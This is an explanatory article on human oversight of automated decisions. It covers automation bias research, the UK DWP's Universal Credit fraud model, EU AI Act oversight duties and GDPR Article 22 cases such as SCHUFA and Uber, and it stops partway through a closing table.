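# How well people oversee automated decisions: legal duties, automation bias and the reading of AI outputs

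## What it means to oversee an automated decision

Human oversight of an automated decision means that a person, the overseer, checks what a computer system decides or recommends and can disregard or reverse it. Benefits offices, hospitals, employers and armed forces all rely on overseers, and more and more laws require them. Oversight assumes that these people will catch the system's mistakes. Psychologists have tested this assumption since the 1990s and found that people often miss mistakes and sometimes reject correct outputs.

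### One request, from input to decision

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes or out of work. New claimants who cannot wait for their first payment can ask for an advance, and in 2024–25 the department paid out 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record published in December 2025, describes how requests are handled. A machine-learning classifier, trained on the outcomes of past advances, receives data from the claim in real time and estimates the probability that the request is fraudulent. If the score passes a threshold, according to the barristers' magazine Counsel, the request goes to a member of staff. The staff member looks at all the available and relevant information and approves or declines the request. A claimant who is refused can appeal or ask again,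 and the refusal does not automatically end their Universal Credit claim.

Unusually, the employee sees no risk score and does not know that a model made the referral, and DWP mixes in requests from a control group "to mitigate against human bias". Many other overseers do see the model's output. A useful comparison is an imaginary officer who does the same job but sees a red "high fraud risk" banner above each flagged file.

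### Systems that advise, systems that act, and decisions reviewed later

Forms of oversight differ in what happens if the overseer does nothing. An advising system produces an output that has no effect until a person adopts it. DWP's flag is an example, because a flagged request waits for an officer. An acting system carries out its own output unless somebody stops it. The same classifier would be an acting system if it cancelled flagged requests at midnight unless an officer had cleared them during the day. In a reviewed system, a person examines the decision after it has taken effect, on appeal or in an audit, and the decision stands if the reviewer does nothing.

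Real systems mix these forms but are sometimes described as if they used only one. DWP's record states that "there is always a human intervention and decision", but it also compares waiting times for flagged requests and those "approved automatically" (the median difference is one day). The statement therefore seems to cover only the requests that the model flags, while others can be approved without anyone looking at them. Before DWP introduced the model and its other data-driven controls, every claimant had to attend a face-to-face appointment. Honest claimants are mostly better off without the appointment, but officers now see few of the frauds that the model misses, and only when the control group or another check happens to pick one up.

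The department is extending the approach. *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (International Business Times UK, November 2026) described a trial of a model that selects Universal Credit claims for review, again with the assurance that staff make all the decisions.

### Bias, error and plain agreement

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated output more than its reliability and the other available evidence justify. The concept comes from aviation. By the 1990s cockpit computers were calculating routes and diagnosing faults, and psychologists working with NASA studied how this affected the crew's own checking. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulated flights with opportunities for automation-related errors. They attributed such errors to a mental shortcut in which people use the machine's cues instead of watching for information and weighing it themselves.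 The term is now also used in medicine, public administration and the EU AI Act.

In *Automation*, Skitka reported on five further studies and distinguished two kinds of error. A commission error means following a wrong automated output, either without checking it or despite contrary evidence. The officer with the red banner commits one by refusing an honest claimant whose papers are all in order. An omission error means missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, the officer sees no banner and pays out on a forged tenancy agreement that a careful reader would have caught. DWP's real officers have little opportunity to make omission errors because most unflagged requests never reach them, but the department as a whole can still make the equivalent mistake.

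People also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which is the tendency to reject an automated output that is right, or to trust a machine less than an equally good human. An example is an officer who saw three wrong flags last week and now clears every flagged file without reading it. An override is any decision by the overseer to reject or change the output, whether or not that decision is correct. The officer's job is to override wrong flags, but overriding a correct one lets a fraud through.

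Agreeing with the model is not in itself a sign of automation bias. An officer who declines a flagged request after finding that the bank account belongs to somebody else agrees with the model and has done the work properly. Giving the flag itself some weight can also be reasonable. DWP reports that the model is around three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as a random sample. If 4 in every 100 randomly chosen requests were fraudulent (an invented figure), about 12 in every 100 flagged requests would be. An officer who knew this would be right to check a flagged request more closely but badly wrong to refuse it on the flag alone, since 88 of every 100 flagged claimants would be honest. Officers show automation bias when they give the flag more weight than its accuracy justifies. The agreement rate cannot show whether they do, because an office that upholds 95% of its flags may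 have an excellent model or staff who have stopped reading the files.

The department's own scoring has this problem. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model – Fairness Assessment* (2025) counts a flag as correct if the officer deciding the request then refuses payment, so the officer's decision serves as the ground truth, the answer treated as correct when an output is scored. If officers could see the flags, the model's measured accuracy would rise each time they deferred to one. Hiding the score protects against this and makes the three-to-one figure more credible, provided that officers do not treat the referral itself as a warning. It does not protect against errors that officers and the model share, which are fairly likely because the model learned from the outcomes of earlier requests.

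### Noticing, understanding, and being able to act

A person overseeing an automated decision has to understand what an output means, notice when it is wrong, and have the power and time to do something about it.

An officer needs evidence from outside the system to notice that it is wrong. In the benefits case, some of that evidence comes from the claimant. According to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*, the model over-referred non-UK nationals and claimants aged 45 and above, and these groups were more likely to have to find additional evidence for their claims. DWP's fairness assessment found that the model flagged non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, but officers refused flagged requests from both groups at an equivalent rate. If those refusals were sound, a larger share of honest non-UK claimants than of honest UK claimants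 went through a check that found nothing. An officer who overrides a wrong flag corrects the decision, but the claimant has already had the delay and the paperwork.

A fraud flag is harder to understand than it looks. It shows only that an estimated probability has crossed a threshold. In October 2026 a minister told an MP that the department does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). On that account, a flag is a request for a check before payment. The fairness assessment, however, describes the flagged requests that officers turn down as "confirmed to be fraudulent". Two officers could decide the same file differently if one reads the flag as an accusation and the other reads it as a request for a check.

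A confidence score is a system's estimate of how likely its output is to be correct. Showing overseers this score would not be enough for them to judge the output, because the score may not match how often the system is correct. Emotion labels are even harder to judge. If software labels a claimant's voice on the telephone as "stressed", the overseer needs to know whether the label describes the sound of the voice or what the person feels before judging whether it is right.

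Lack of power is the smallest problem at DWP, because the officer can approve a flagged request. Outsiders cannot estimate how much time each file gets, because the department withholds figures on how often it uses the model. The transparency record's entry for "required training" is only "N/A". This follows from the design, since the department cannot train officers to recognise the model's typical mistakes if they cannot tell which cases it referred. Hiding the output keeps officers from deferring to the model too much, but it also prevents them from learning where the model tends to fail.

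### How researchers measure reliance

Measuring automation bias requires cases with a known right answer. Researchers then compare people's decisions with and without the system's output, separately for cases where the output is right and cases where it is wrong.

In Skitka's first study, for example, 80 undergraduates performed a simplified flying task on a computer. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their symbol passed a waypoint on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. There were 100 events across eight sessions of just over eight minutes each. The aid gave the right instruction on 88, gave no message on six and gave a wrong instruction on six. Skitka told this half that the aid was not completely reliable, and that the gauges and the map always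 were.

| Output of the aid | Events | Average with the aid | Average without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right instruction | 88 | 83.03 correct | 71.85 correct |
| No message | 6 | 2.44 missed | 0.18 missed |
| Wrong instruction | 6 | 3.92 followed | no instruction to follow |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 correct | 83.68 correct |

The aid made people better overall but much worse on the events where it failed. Only one participant followed none of the six wrong instructions, and 23% followed all of them. Judging the aid requires both the overall result in the bottom row and the results on its failures, because its net effect depends on how often it fails. On these averages, people with the aid gave about 11 more correct answers on the 88 ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the 12 faulty ones. If they had kept behaving the same way, the advantage would have disappeared once roughly one event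 in five was faulty, though in practice they might have grown warier.

Participants followed the aid's wrong instructions even though they underestimated its reliability. They put it at about 81% for announcing events and 82% for giving correct instructions, when the true figure for each was 94%, so blind faith does not explain the result. Difficulty understanding the aid does not explain it either, because the instructions were plain, the contrary evidence was on the same screen, and anyone could press a different button. Participants either did not check that evidence or gave too little weight to what they saw. They were under some time pressure, since a gauge returned to normal after ten seconds.

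These participants were students earning course credit, and a joystick task is very different from work in a benefits office, but later research suggests that the pattern is more general. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experimental literature in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that imperfect decision aids lead to both omission and commission errors. They also found that complacency, a related lapse in monitoring that appears when people juggle several tasks, affects experts as well as novices and does not go away with simple practice. For current AI tools, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions in an annotation task. Participants corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort.

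Skitka compared two groups of people, but another method has the same people judge each case twice, which shows who changed their answer after seeing the output. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI estimate in view. They counted how often an expert gave up a correct first answer for wrong advice, and put the rate at about 7%. This is a stricter test than counting wrong answers that match the AI's, because a person can make the same mistake independently. However, experts who repeat a difficult estimate two weeks later will change some answers even without advice, and measuring how many would require a group that repeated the task unaided.

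Where the answer is a number, researchers can also measure how far a person moved. The weight of advice divides the distance from the first estimate to the final one by the distance from the first estimate to the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A pathologist who first estimates 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has a weight of advice of 0.5, because she moved half the way to the AI's estimate. Staying at 40% gives 0 and adopting 60% gives 1. Moving away from the advice, to 30%, gives −0.5, which Rosbach and colleagues read as a sign of distrust. The weight is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the formula divides by the difference between them. It also doesn't show whether moving was wise. Rosbach and colleagues note that going halfway towards sound, independent advice is generally rational,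 and that people on average go only about 30% of the way. By that standard, the common mistake would be relying too little on advice, so the weight of advice can't show bias unless the right answer is also known.

### What each kind of evidence can answer

Experiments like these can show that an output changed people's decisions, and in which direction, because the experimenter controls the output and knows the correct answer. They are weaker evidence of how people decide after months in the job, with real claimants and a queue of cases. Legal texts set out what an overseer must be able to do and who must make that possible, but a duty to notice errors is not evidence that anyone can notice them. Theories of attention and trust offer explanations for the failures and can help predict which working conditions will make them worse. Surveys can establish what people believe an output means,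 which matters most for emotion labels, but their answers may be a poor guide to how they act on the output at work.

Records of systems in use are the most direct evidence of how people oversee automated decisions, but they usually don't show which decisions were correct. In a letter to MPs, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) reported that over three years its staff had rejected around 7,000 requests for Universal Credit advances that its model had marked as high risk, for a direct saving of less than £5 million. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, puts this at about 2,300 rejections a year, compared with 1.4 million advances paid in 2024–25. The 7,000 rejections include only cases where staff accepted the model's flag. Judging how well staff oversaw the model would also require the number of flags they overrode and an independent way to check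 whether staff or the model had been right.

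## What the EU AI Act requires of overseers, providers and deployers

The EU AI Act places oversight duties on two parties, the provider and the deployer. The provider develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer, such as an employer or a benefits office, uses the system under its own authority. Overseers have no duties of their own under the Act, which instead requires the provider and the deployer to enable them to oversee the system.

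These duties cover only high-risk AI systems. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one (Annex I), or if its use is listed in Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives exam scoring, CV sorting and credit scoring as examples of listed uses. According to Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), the Commission expects 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market to be high-risk.

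Under the Commission's draft guidelines, quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". However, Article 6(3) lets a provider take a system with a listed use out of the high-risk class by judging for itself that the system poses no significant risk, for example because it only checks an assessment that a person has already completed. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people can over-rely on a system that is only meant to support them, and that no authority reviews the provider's judgement beforehand. But the exemption never applies to a listed system that profiles individuals.

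### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The official text in the European Commission's *Article 14* first requires providers to build high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them "effectively" while they are in use.

Under the second paragraph, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. These include risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee, and especially risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. Oversight is therefore a last safeguard, and it covers more than inaccurate outputs, since a CV-sorting tool could predict managers' past choices perfectly and still discriminate.

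Under the third paragraph, oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For instance, the maker of a CV-sorting tool might show each CV next to its score and specify that a second recruiter should read a sample of the rejected applications.

The fourth paragraph lists five things the provider must enable overseers to do. The right-hand column of the table applies them to an imaginary benefits office where officers see a fraud flag.

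| The overseer must be able to | In the benefits office |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for faults | Know which groups the model flags too often, and notice if the number of flags suddenly doubles |
| Remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on outputs | Remember that a flag can colour the reading of an honest claimant's papers |
| Correctly interpret the output | Know that a flag means an estimate above a threshold |
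| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Approve a flagged request, or decide a case without the model |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | Halt the automatic referrals so that requests return to ordinary handling |

Providers have to enable these five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so they can argue that a simple tool needs less. The list covers understanding and the power to act fairly well, but it doesn't mention time. An officer with two minutes per file may have all five abilities and be unable to use them. The entry on automation bias is the only one that describes a state of mind rather than something the overseer can do.

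The fifth paragraph adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people, typically at a distance, by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a refused entry, so the exception could remove the second check where mistakes are most harmful.

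How much the second reviewer adds depends on whether the two people really check the match "separately". If each reviewer wrongly confirmed 20% of false matches (an invented figure) and their mistakes were independent, both would confirm only 4%. If the second reviewer saw the first one's verdict and always followed it, the rate would stay at 20%. Reviewers who never speak to each other will still share some errors, because they look at the same blurred image and know that the system has already flagged a match.

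### What "correctly interpret" adds

To interpret the words "high fraud risk" on a screen correctly, an officer has to know what the system estimated, from what data, and what follows if the estimate is right. If one officer takes DWP's flag as an accusation and another as a request for a check, at least one of them has misinterpreted it.

Interpreting an output correctly differs from knowing the system's general limitations. An officer may know that a model is wrong in one case in ten and still misread a score of 0.8 as the share of the payment at risk. Interpreting an output also differs from deciding whether to agree with it, since an officer can understand what a flag means and conclude that it is wrong.

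Overseers can meet the duty to interpret outputs correctly only if a correct reading exists and the provider can state it. For a fraud score, this mostly takes good documentation. It is much less clear that an emotion label, which the Act bans in workplaces and schools and otherwise treats as high-risk, has a correct reading that the provider can state. Article 14 requires taking into account the "interpretation tools and methods available", but a tool that highlights the words or pixels behind an output helps only if the overseer knows what the output was supposed to measure.

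### What the deployer must supply

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act does not specify how much of each is necessary. On a natural reading, authority means that an officer can approve a flagged request without first having to persuade a manager. Support most likely includes the time needed for oversight, which Article 14 does not mention.

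Much of what overseers know about a system will come from its instructions for use, which Article 13 requires the provider to supply. The instructions must cover the system's capabilities and limitations (including its expected accuracy), the information deployers need to interpret the output, and the oversight measures under Article 14. The deployer must follow these instructions when using the system, so a provider that wants a second recruiter to check rejected applications has to say so in them.

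A more general duty applies to all providers and deployers, whether or not their systems are high-risk. It concerns their staff's AI literacy, the skills and knowledge people need to use AI sensibly. Organisations originally had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the AI Act, weakened this duty. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development" of AI literacy, but need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. Lawmakers made the change because they considered the stricter duty a burden, particularly on smaller companies. Articles 13, 14 and 26 kept their wording, so a deployer of a high-risk system will still need overseers with the necessary training, and a general course on AI may not be enough.

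### When the duties start to apply

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply to listed uses on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review, and its final text sets the following dates.

| What applies | Date |
|---|---|
| AI literacy duty | Since 2 February 2025, with the weaker wording since 27 July 2026 |
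| High-risk duties for listed uses (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |
| Compliance for high-risk systems intended for public authorities and already on the market or in service | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The high-risk duties will apply to systems released before the deadline only if their design changes significantly after that date, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The European Parliament and Council also explain that releasing a single unit before the deadline is enough to exempt a whole type and model. If a company lawfully sells its first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027, it can go on selling the unchanged tool to new employers for years, and the recruiters who oversee it will not be entitled to the abilities in Article 14. AI products often change quickly, which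 limits the exemption, but the exemption also gives companies a reason to leave a poor oversight screen unchanged.

Some products may never come under Article 14 in full. The Omnibus moved machinery to a separate regime, under which the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules. For other regulated products, the Commission can limit individual duties, including those on oversight, where existing product law already protects people equally well.

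### Standards and guidance are still in draft

The Act leaves the practical detail to harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If a provider follows one, authorities presume that its system meets the corresponding requirements (the "presumption of conformity"). According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management in organisations that provide AI. The others, including the one on human oversight, were still in development.

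The German standards institute, DIN, published a draft of the oversight standard on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. The contents of the draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), follow Article 14 closely, with clauses on interpreting outputs, on disregarding, overriding and reversing them, and on bringing a system to a safe state. Other clauses fill gaps in the law by covering the time available to react, overload, and ways to keep the two reviewers of a biometric match independent of each other. The draft also has one clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it. Article 14 mentions only awareness, so the testing clause could matter a good deal if it stays in the final version. DIN describes the main audience as organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, which means mostly providers.

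The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are working on a parallel text, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), whose public enquiry closed in February 2026. It may influence practice, but following it would not by itself create a presumption of conformity under EU law.

These documents will settle questions that lawmakers left open, and outsiders have a limited view of how the drafters decide them. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked for more openness about the process, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

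The European Commission's guidance is also late, and so far it helps companies work out whether a system is high-risk but does not explain how to oversee one. The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) were due on 2 February and appeared on 19 May. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reported that comments were open until 23 June and that the date of a final version was unclear. Under the Omnibus, the Commission must also issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, which include both oversight articles. The text sets no date for these, though its preamble calls for supporting measures "in due time".

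### A duty to know about the bias

Laux and Ruschemeier, legal scholars at Oxford and Hagen, know of no EU law before the AI Act that names a cognitive bias. They find it odd that lawmakers chose automation bias, because overseers are prone to other biases too and the legislative record hardly explains the choice.

Laux and Ruschemeier first object that providers must enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, but the wording does not oblige anyone to reduce it. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat this as a duty to notify and meet it with a paragraph in the manual. The wording also leaves out useful measures that don't rely on awareness, such as a lighter caseload, which can reduce automation bias.

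Laux and Ruschemeier propose a stricter reading. Because the first paragraph of Article 14 requires effective oversight, they argue, providers should have to take measures that make bias less likely and check whether those measures work. This reading fits the article's purpose, but a provider could answer that lawmakers chose a weaker verb for this one ability and qualified the whole list with "appropriate and proportionate". Laux and Ruschemeier also accept that the wording may be cautious because the research is still unsettled. No court can resolve the question before the duty applies.

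The second objection is that the Act gives the duty to the wrong party, or to only one of the right ones. Article 14 names only the provider because the Act follows EU product safety law, which regulates whoever makes the product. The psychological literature does link automation bias to the design of the interface and the information on it, which the provider controls. But it also links it to tiredness, training, workload, task complexity and whether people have to answer for their decisions, most of which the deployer controls. Even a well-designed interface may not prevent automation bias if the deployer allows only 30 seconds per case.

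Article 26(2) partly fills this gap by requiring that overseers have the "necessary" training and support. It does not mention automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier argue that "necessary" should be interpreted in light of Article 14. Deployers would then have to make overseers aware of the bias to the extent that deployers control its causes. The argument is plausible, but a deployer that wants to avoid the expense can wait for a court to confirm it.

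### Why a single decision proves so little

A breach of Article 14 can lead to a substantial fine, so somebody may have to prove that automation bias occurred. Legal cases usually concern one decision or a few, but Laux and Ruschemeier point out that one decision will rarely be enough to prove it, because psychologists establish a bias from patterns across many decisions.

Suppose an experiment finds that officers wrongly refuse 10 of every 100 honest claimants when they see no flag, and 30 of every 100 when they see a false flag. This would clearly show that false flags cause harm, but not whether a flag caused a particular refusal. If one of the 30 claimants goes to court, and the flags caused 20 of the refusals while the other 10 would have happened anyway, there is a two in three chance that the flag caused this claimant's refusal. The file may not show which group the case belongs to,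 because an officer who misread a bank statement unaided writes the same refusal as one who deferred to the flag.

Rerunning the office's work as an experiment would help, but Laux and Ruschemeier expect it to be too expensive in most cases. If someone developed a standard psychological test for automation bias, it might be cheaper, but they are wary of that too, because researchers still dispute how well the best-known test of unconscious social bias predicts behaviour. For now they consider expert testimony the only viable option. A psychologist could look at what the overseers had learned about automation bias and check the time stamps on their decisions. Forty approvals in ten minutes would be strong evidence that nobody read the files, though it would not show that any particular approval was wrong.

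### Three women, four men and an 80% threshold

To call a decision biased, a court also needs to know what the unbiased decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier illustrate the difficulty with an example from Langer, Baum and Schlicker. The provider of a hiring tool sets its own fairness test, under which every group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten women and ten men apply, and the tool selects three women and four men for interview.

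selection rate for women = 3 ÷ 10 = 0.30

selection rate for men = 4 ÷ 10 = 0.40

ratio = 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75, or 75%

The result is below 80%, so the selection is unfair by the provider's test. The overseer may still look at the applications and conclude that the selection was fair. A court would apply EU non-discrimination law, which has so far relied less on statistics than on context and judges' intuition. The overseer is supposed to protect fundamental rights, so they are not bound by the provider's 80% threshold.

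The overseer has good reason to distrust the ratio here. With seven interviews and two groups of ten, the most even split possible is three and four, a ratio of 75%, so even a random selection would always fail. If 300 of 1,000 women and 400 of 1,000 men got interviews, the ratio would also be 75%, but chance would be a very poor explanation for it.

Suppose a hiring tool displays a red fairness warning about a list of candidates, and the recruiter scraps the list because of it. By the provider's standard, she has corrected an unfair output, but if a court would have found the list lawful, she may have made a commission error by following a wrong warning. Counting her errors therefore requires first deciding whose standard to treat as the ground truth.

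This problem affects some oversight tasks much more than others. Whether a bank account belongs to the claimant, or whether two photographs show the same person, does not depend on anyone's idea of fairness, so it is possible in principle to test overseers of such tasks against known answers. But the example shows that a provider cannot settle the matter for every task by writing a threshold into the instructions.

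### The proposed remedy and the risk of overcorrection

Laux and Ruschemeier want the harmonised standards to refer to the current state of research on automation bias and on how people work with AI. Providers, and ideally deployers, would then have to keep up with psychological research on the bias's causes and remedies. The standards themselves could name specific measures, which could be revised as the evidence changes.

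The proposal would allow a law written in 2024 to take account of later psychological research, but companies would be less certain whether they complied. It is easier for a company to show that it installed a stop button than that it followed research on which experts disagree, and a small company may have nobody who can read that research. The proposal would probably work best if an expert body translated the research into dated requirements, so that a provider knew which version applied to its product. It would also have to bind deployers, because providers cannot change the workload that some of the research concerns.

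Any measure against automation bias can go too far and lead overseers to reject correct outputs. The Act mentions automation bias but not this opposite error. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the omission could reflect a choice to accept human mistakes as long as the machine does not take over the decision. They also warn that it gives providers an incentive to protect themselves by making the system present its own outputs as doubtful. Deployers and the people whose cases are at stake are then worse off when overseers reject good recommendations.

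Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, 950 right and 50 wrong, and overseers at first follow them all. After a campaign against automation bias, they override 40 of the wrong ones but also 95 of the right ones.

| | Wrong outputs followed | Right outputs rejected | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the campaign | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| After the campaign | 10 | 95 | 105 |

Automation bias has fallen by any measure, but errors have more than doubled. The campaign is still worthwhile if following a wrong output does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as rejecting a right one (95 ÷ 40). That may well be true of a false biometric match, but it is less likely when either error would lose somebody a job interview. An inspector who counted only the first column would approve of the campaign in both cases. In the published version of their article, Laux and Ruschemeier say that providers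 could instead design for the lowest expected harm from errors in both directions, but that this would exceed what Article 14 requires.

### Checklists and tests as proof of compliance

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two basic ways to check whether a deployer's oversight meets the law, at opposite ends of a range. At one end, an auditor works through a checklist, checking, for example, whether the overseer has been made aware of the tendency to overtrust outputs, has had adequate training and has a stop button. At the other end, researchers watch overseers at work for a set period and record whether they detect bad outputs, step in when necessary and override the right ones.

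Checklists are inexpensive and auditors know how to use them, but oversight can fail even when every item is satisfied. The students in Skitka's study, for example, were warned about the aid and were free to ignore its instructions, yet they followed most of the wrong ones. A longer list does not solve this because, as Langer and colleagues note, there is no natural limit to what it could include, from each overseer's skills to the maximum length of a shift.

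Tests measure how well people oversee automated decisions, but running them requires training in experimental methods, and a result from one office may not apply to another. It is also unclear how often to repeat them, since a software update or a change of staff could invalidate an old result.

Testing overseers also requires a large sample. An overseer who catches 8 of 10 planted errors scores 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97%, so the overseer could be poor or excellent. Catching 80 of 100 narrows the interval to between 71% and 87%. If 3% of the system's outputs are wrong, an office would have to review more than 3,000 ordinary cases to encounter 100 errors. Planting extra errors is quicker, but overseers who see errors often may become more alert than they normally are.

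Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with tests, for instance by running a test when a checklist gives no clear answer. But if the checklist gives a clear answer that is wrong, nobody will run the test. It may be better to choose the method according to the ability being assessed. An auditor can establish from documents, or by trying the controls, that an officer is able to override an output or stop the system. Finding out whether officers interpret outputs correctly and notice errors requires testing them on cases with known answers. To spread the cost, a provider could run one such test on a realistic sample for all its customers. Each deployer would then need to check only whether its own workload and training resembled the test conditions.

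Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always explain afterwards why its form of oversight was the best possible. Small businesses, meanwhile, may avoid useful systems because they cannot tell what the law requires of them.

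## Human review in other laws, and the case against relying on it

The AI Act's oversight duties will not apply before December 2027, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has limited automated decisions since 2018. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Article 22's protection depends on whether a person took part in the decision, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act sets out what overseers must be able to do.

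### What Article 22 forbids and allows

Article 22 of the GDPR is worded as a right, but in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) treated it as a prohibition that applies even if nobody complains. An organisation can make a solely automated decision only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

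A bank that relies on one of the exceptions in Article 22 can let software refuse a loan, but the customer can then ask for a person to review the case. If an employee decides each application instead, the decisions may fall outside Article 22, and customers then lose the right to that review. Organisations therefore have a reason to give an employee a minimal role in each decision.

Europe's data protection authorities have tried to close this gap with guidance that counts human intervention only if it is more than symbolic and comes from somebody with the authority and competence to change the decision (Metikoš 2023, *Leg het me nog één keer uit*). Under this reading, a decision can be "solely" automated even if an employee clicked the button.

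### When the score is the decision

OQ, the claimant in the CJEU case, was refused a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and wanted some of it erased. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined how it calculates scores, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it made no decisions, because its customers decided whether to sign a contract.

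The CJEU applied Article 22's three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must significantly affect the person. SCHUFA's software calculated the score automatically, so the dispute was mainly about whether a score could be a decision. The German court had found that banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was insufficient. Because the banks relied so heavily on the score, the CJEU held that calculating it was itself a decision.

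The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring to OQ, and the bank could not, because it generally does not have the information. Treating the score as the decision puts the duty to explain on the company that knows how the score was produced.

The ruling depends on a finding about how banks behaved, as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, so it does not turn every score into a decision. The judges also did not say how often a bank must follow a score before it draws "strongly" on it. Suppose a benefits office in an EU country refused 98% of the claims that a fraud model flagged. A claimant could argue that the flag was the real decision. A court would have to look at what the officers did, because the refusal rate alone cannot settle the question, just as an agreement rate alone cannot reveal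 automation bias.

### Uber's fraud team

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered a challenge by four drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber argued that software applying dozens of rules took only the first step, and that two members of a risk team made the final decision. Uber said its internal protocols required them to look at other facts and circumstances before confirming fraud.

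The court did not accept this for three of the drivers. Uber had not explained how the employees influenced the outcome, and there was no sign that anyone had contacted these drivers or heard their side. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling, Uber had not shown that the work of its team in Cracow was much more than a "purely symbolic act". The court also had no examples or figures for drivers the team had spoken to after a temporary block and before deciding whether to make it permanent. The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before deactivating his account, which made real human intervention plausible.

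Uber had a written procedure and named a team, but the court wanted evidence of what the team did in these cases. An interview is reasonable though indirect evidence, because it gives the reviewer information that the software lacks. The reviewer may still ignore the answers, and it is also possible to clear a driver by studying the trip records without an interview. The court did not examine how well the team could tell fraud from honest driving, and Article 22 did not require it to.

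A breach is easier to prove when no person took part. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million over driver deactivations. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator that worked on the case, says the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in temporary deactivations for suspected fraud and in both temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. Uber will appeal, as Sterling reported in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, and denies ever having automated permanent deactivations.

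Some decisions are made too often for anyone to review each one. In *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a claim published by Rechtspraak, a foundation argues that Uber also breaches Article 22 when its software sets the driver's pay for each ride and chooses which driver to offer it to. If the claim succeeds, adding a reviewer would hardly be practical, and Uber would have to rely on one of the exceptions or change how it allocates work.

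### Four other tests of adequate involvement

Britain and several US authorities have written their own tests for human involvement in automated decisions. These authorities use human involvement for different purposes, so a reviewer who satisfies one test may not satisfy another.

| Rule | What the test decides | Operative words | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Whether a decision counts as solely automated | "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision" | In force since 5 February 2026 |
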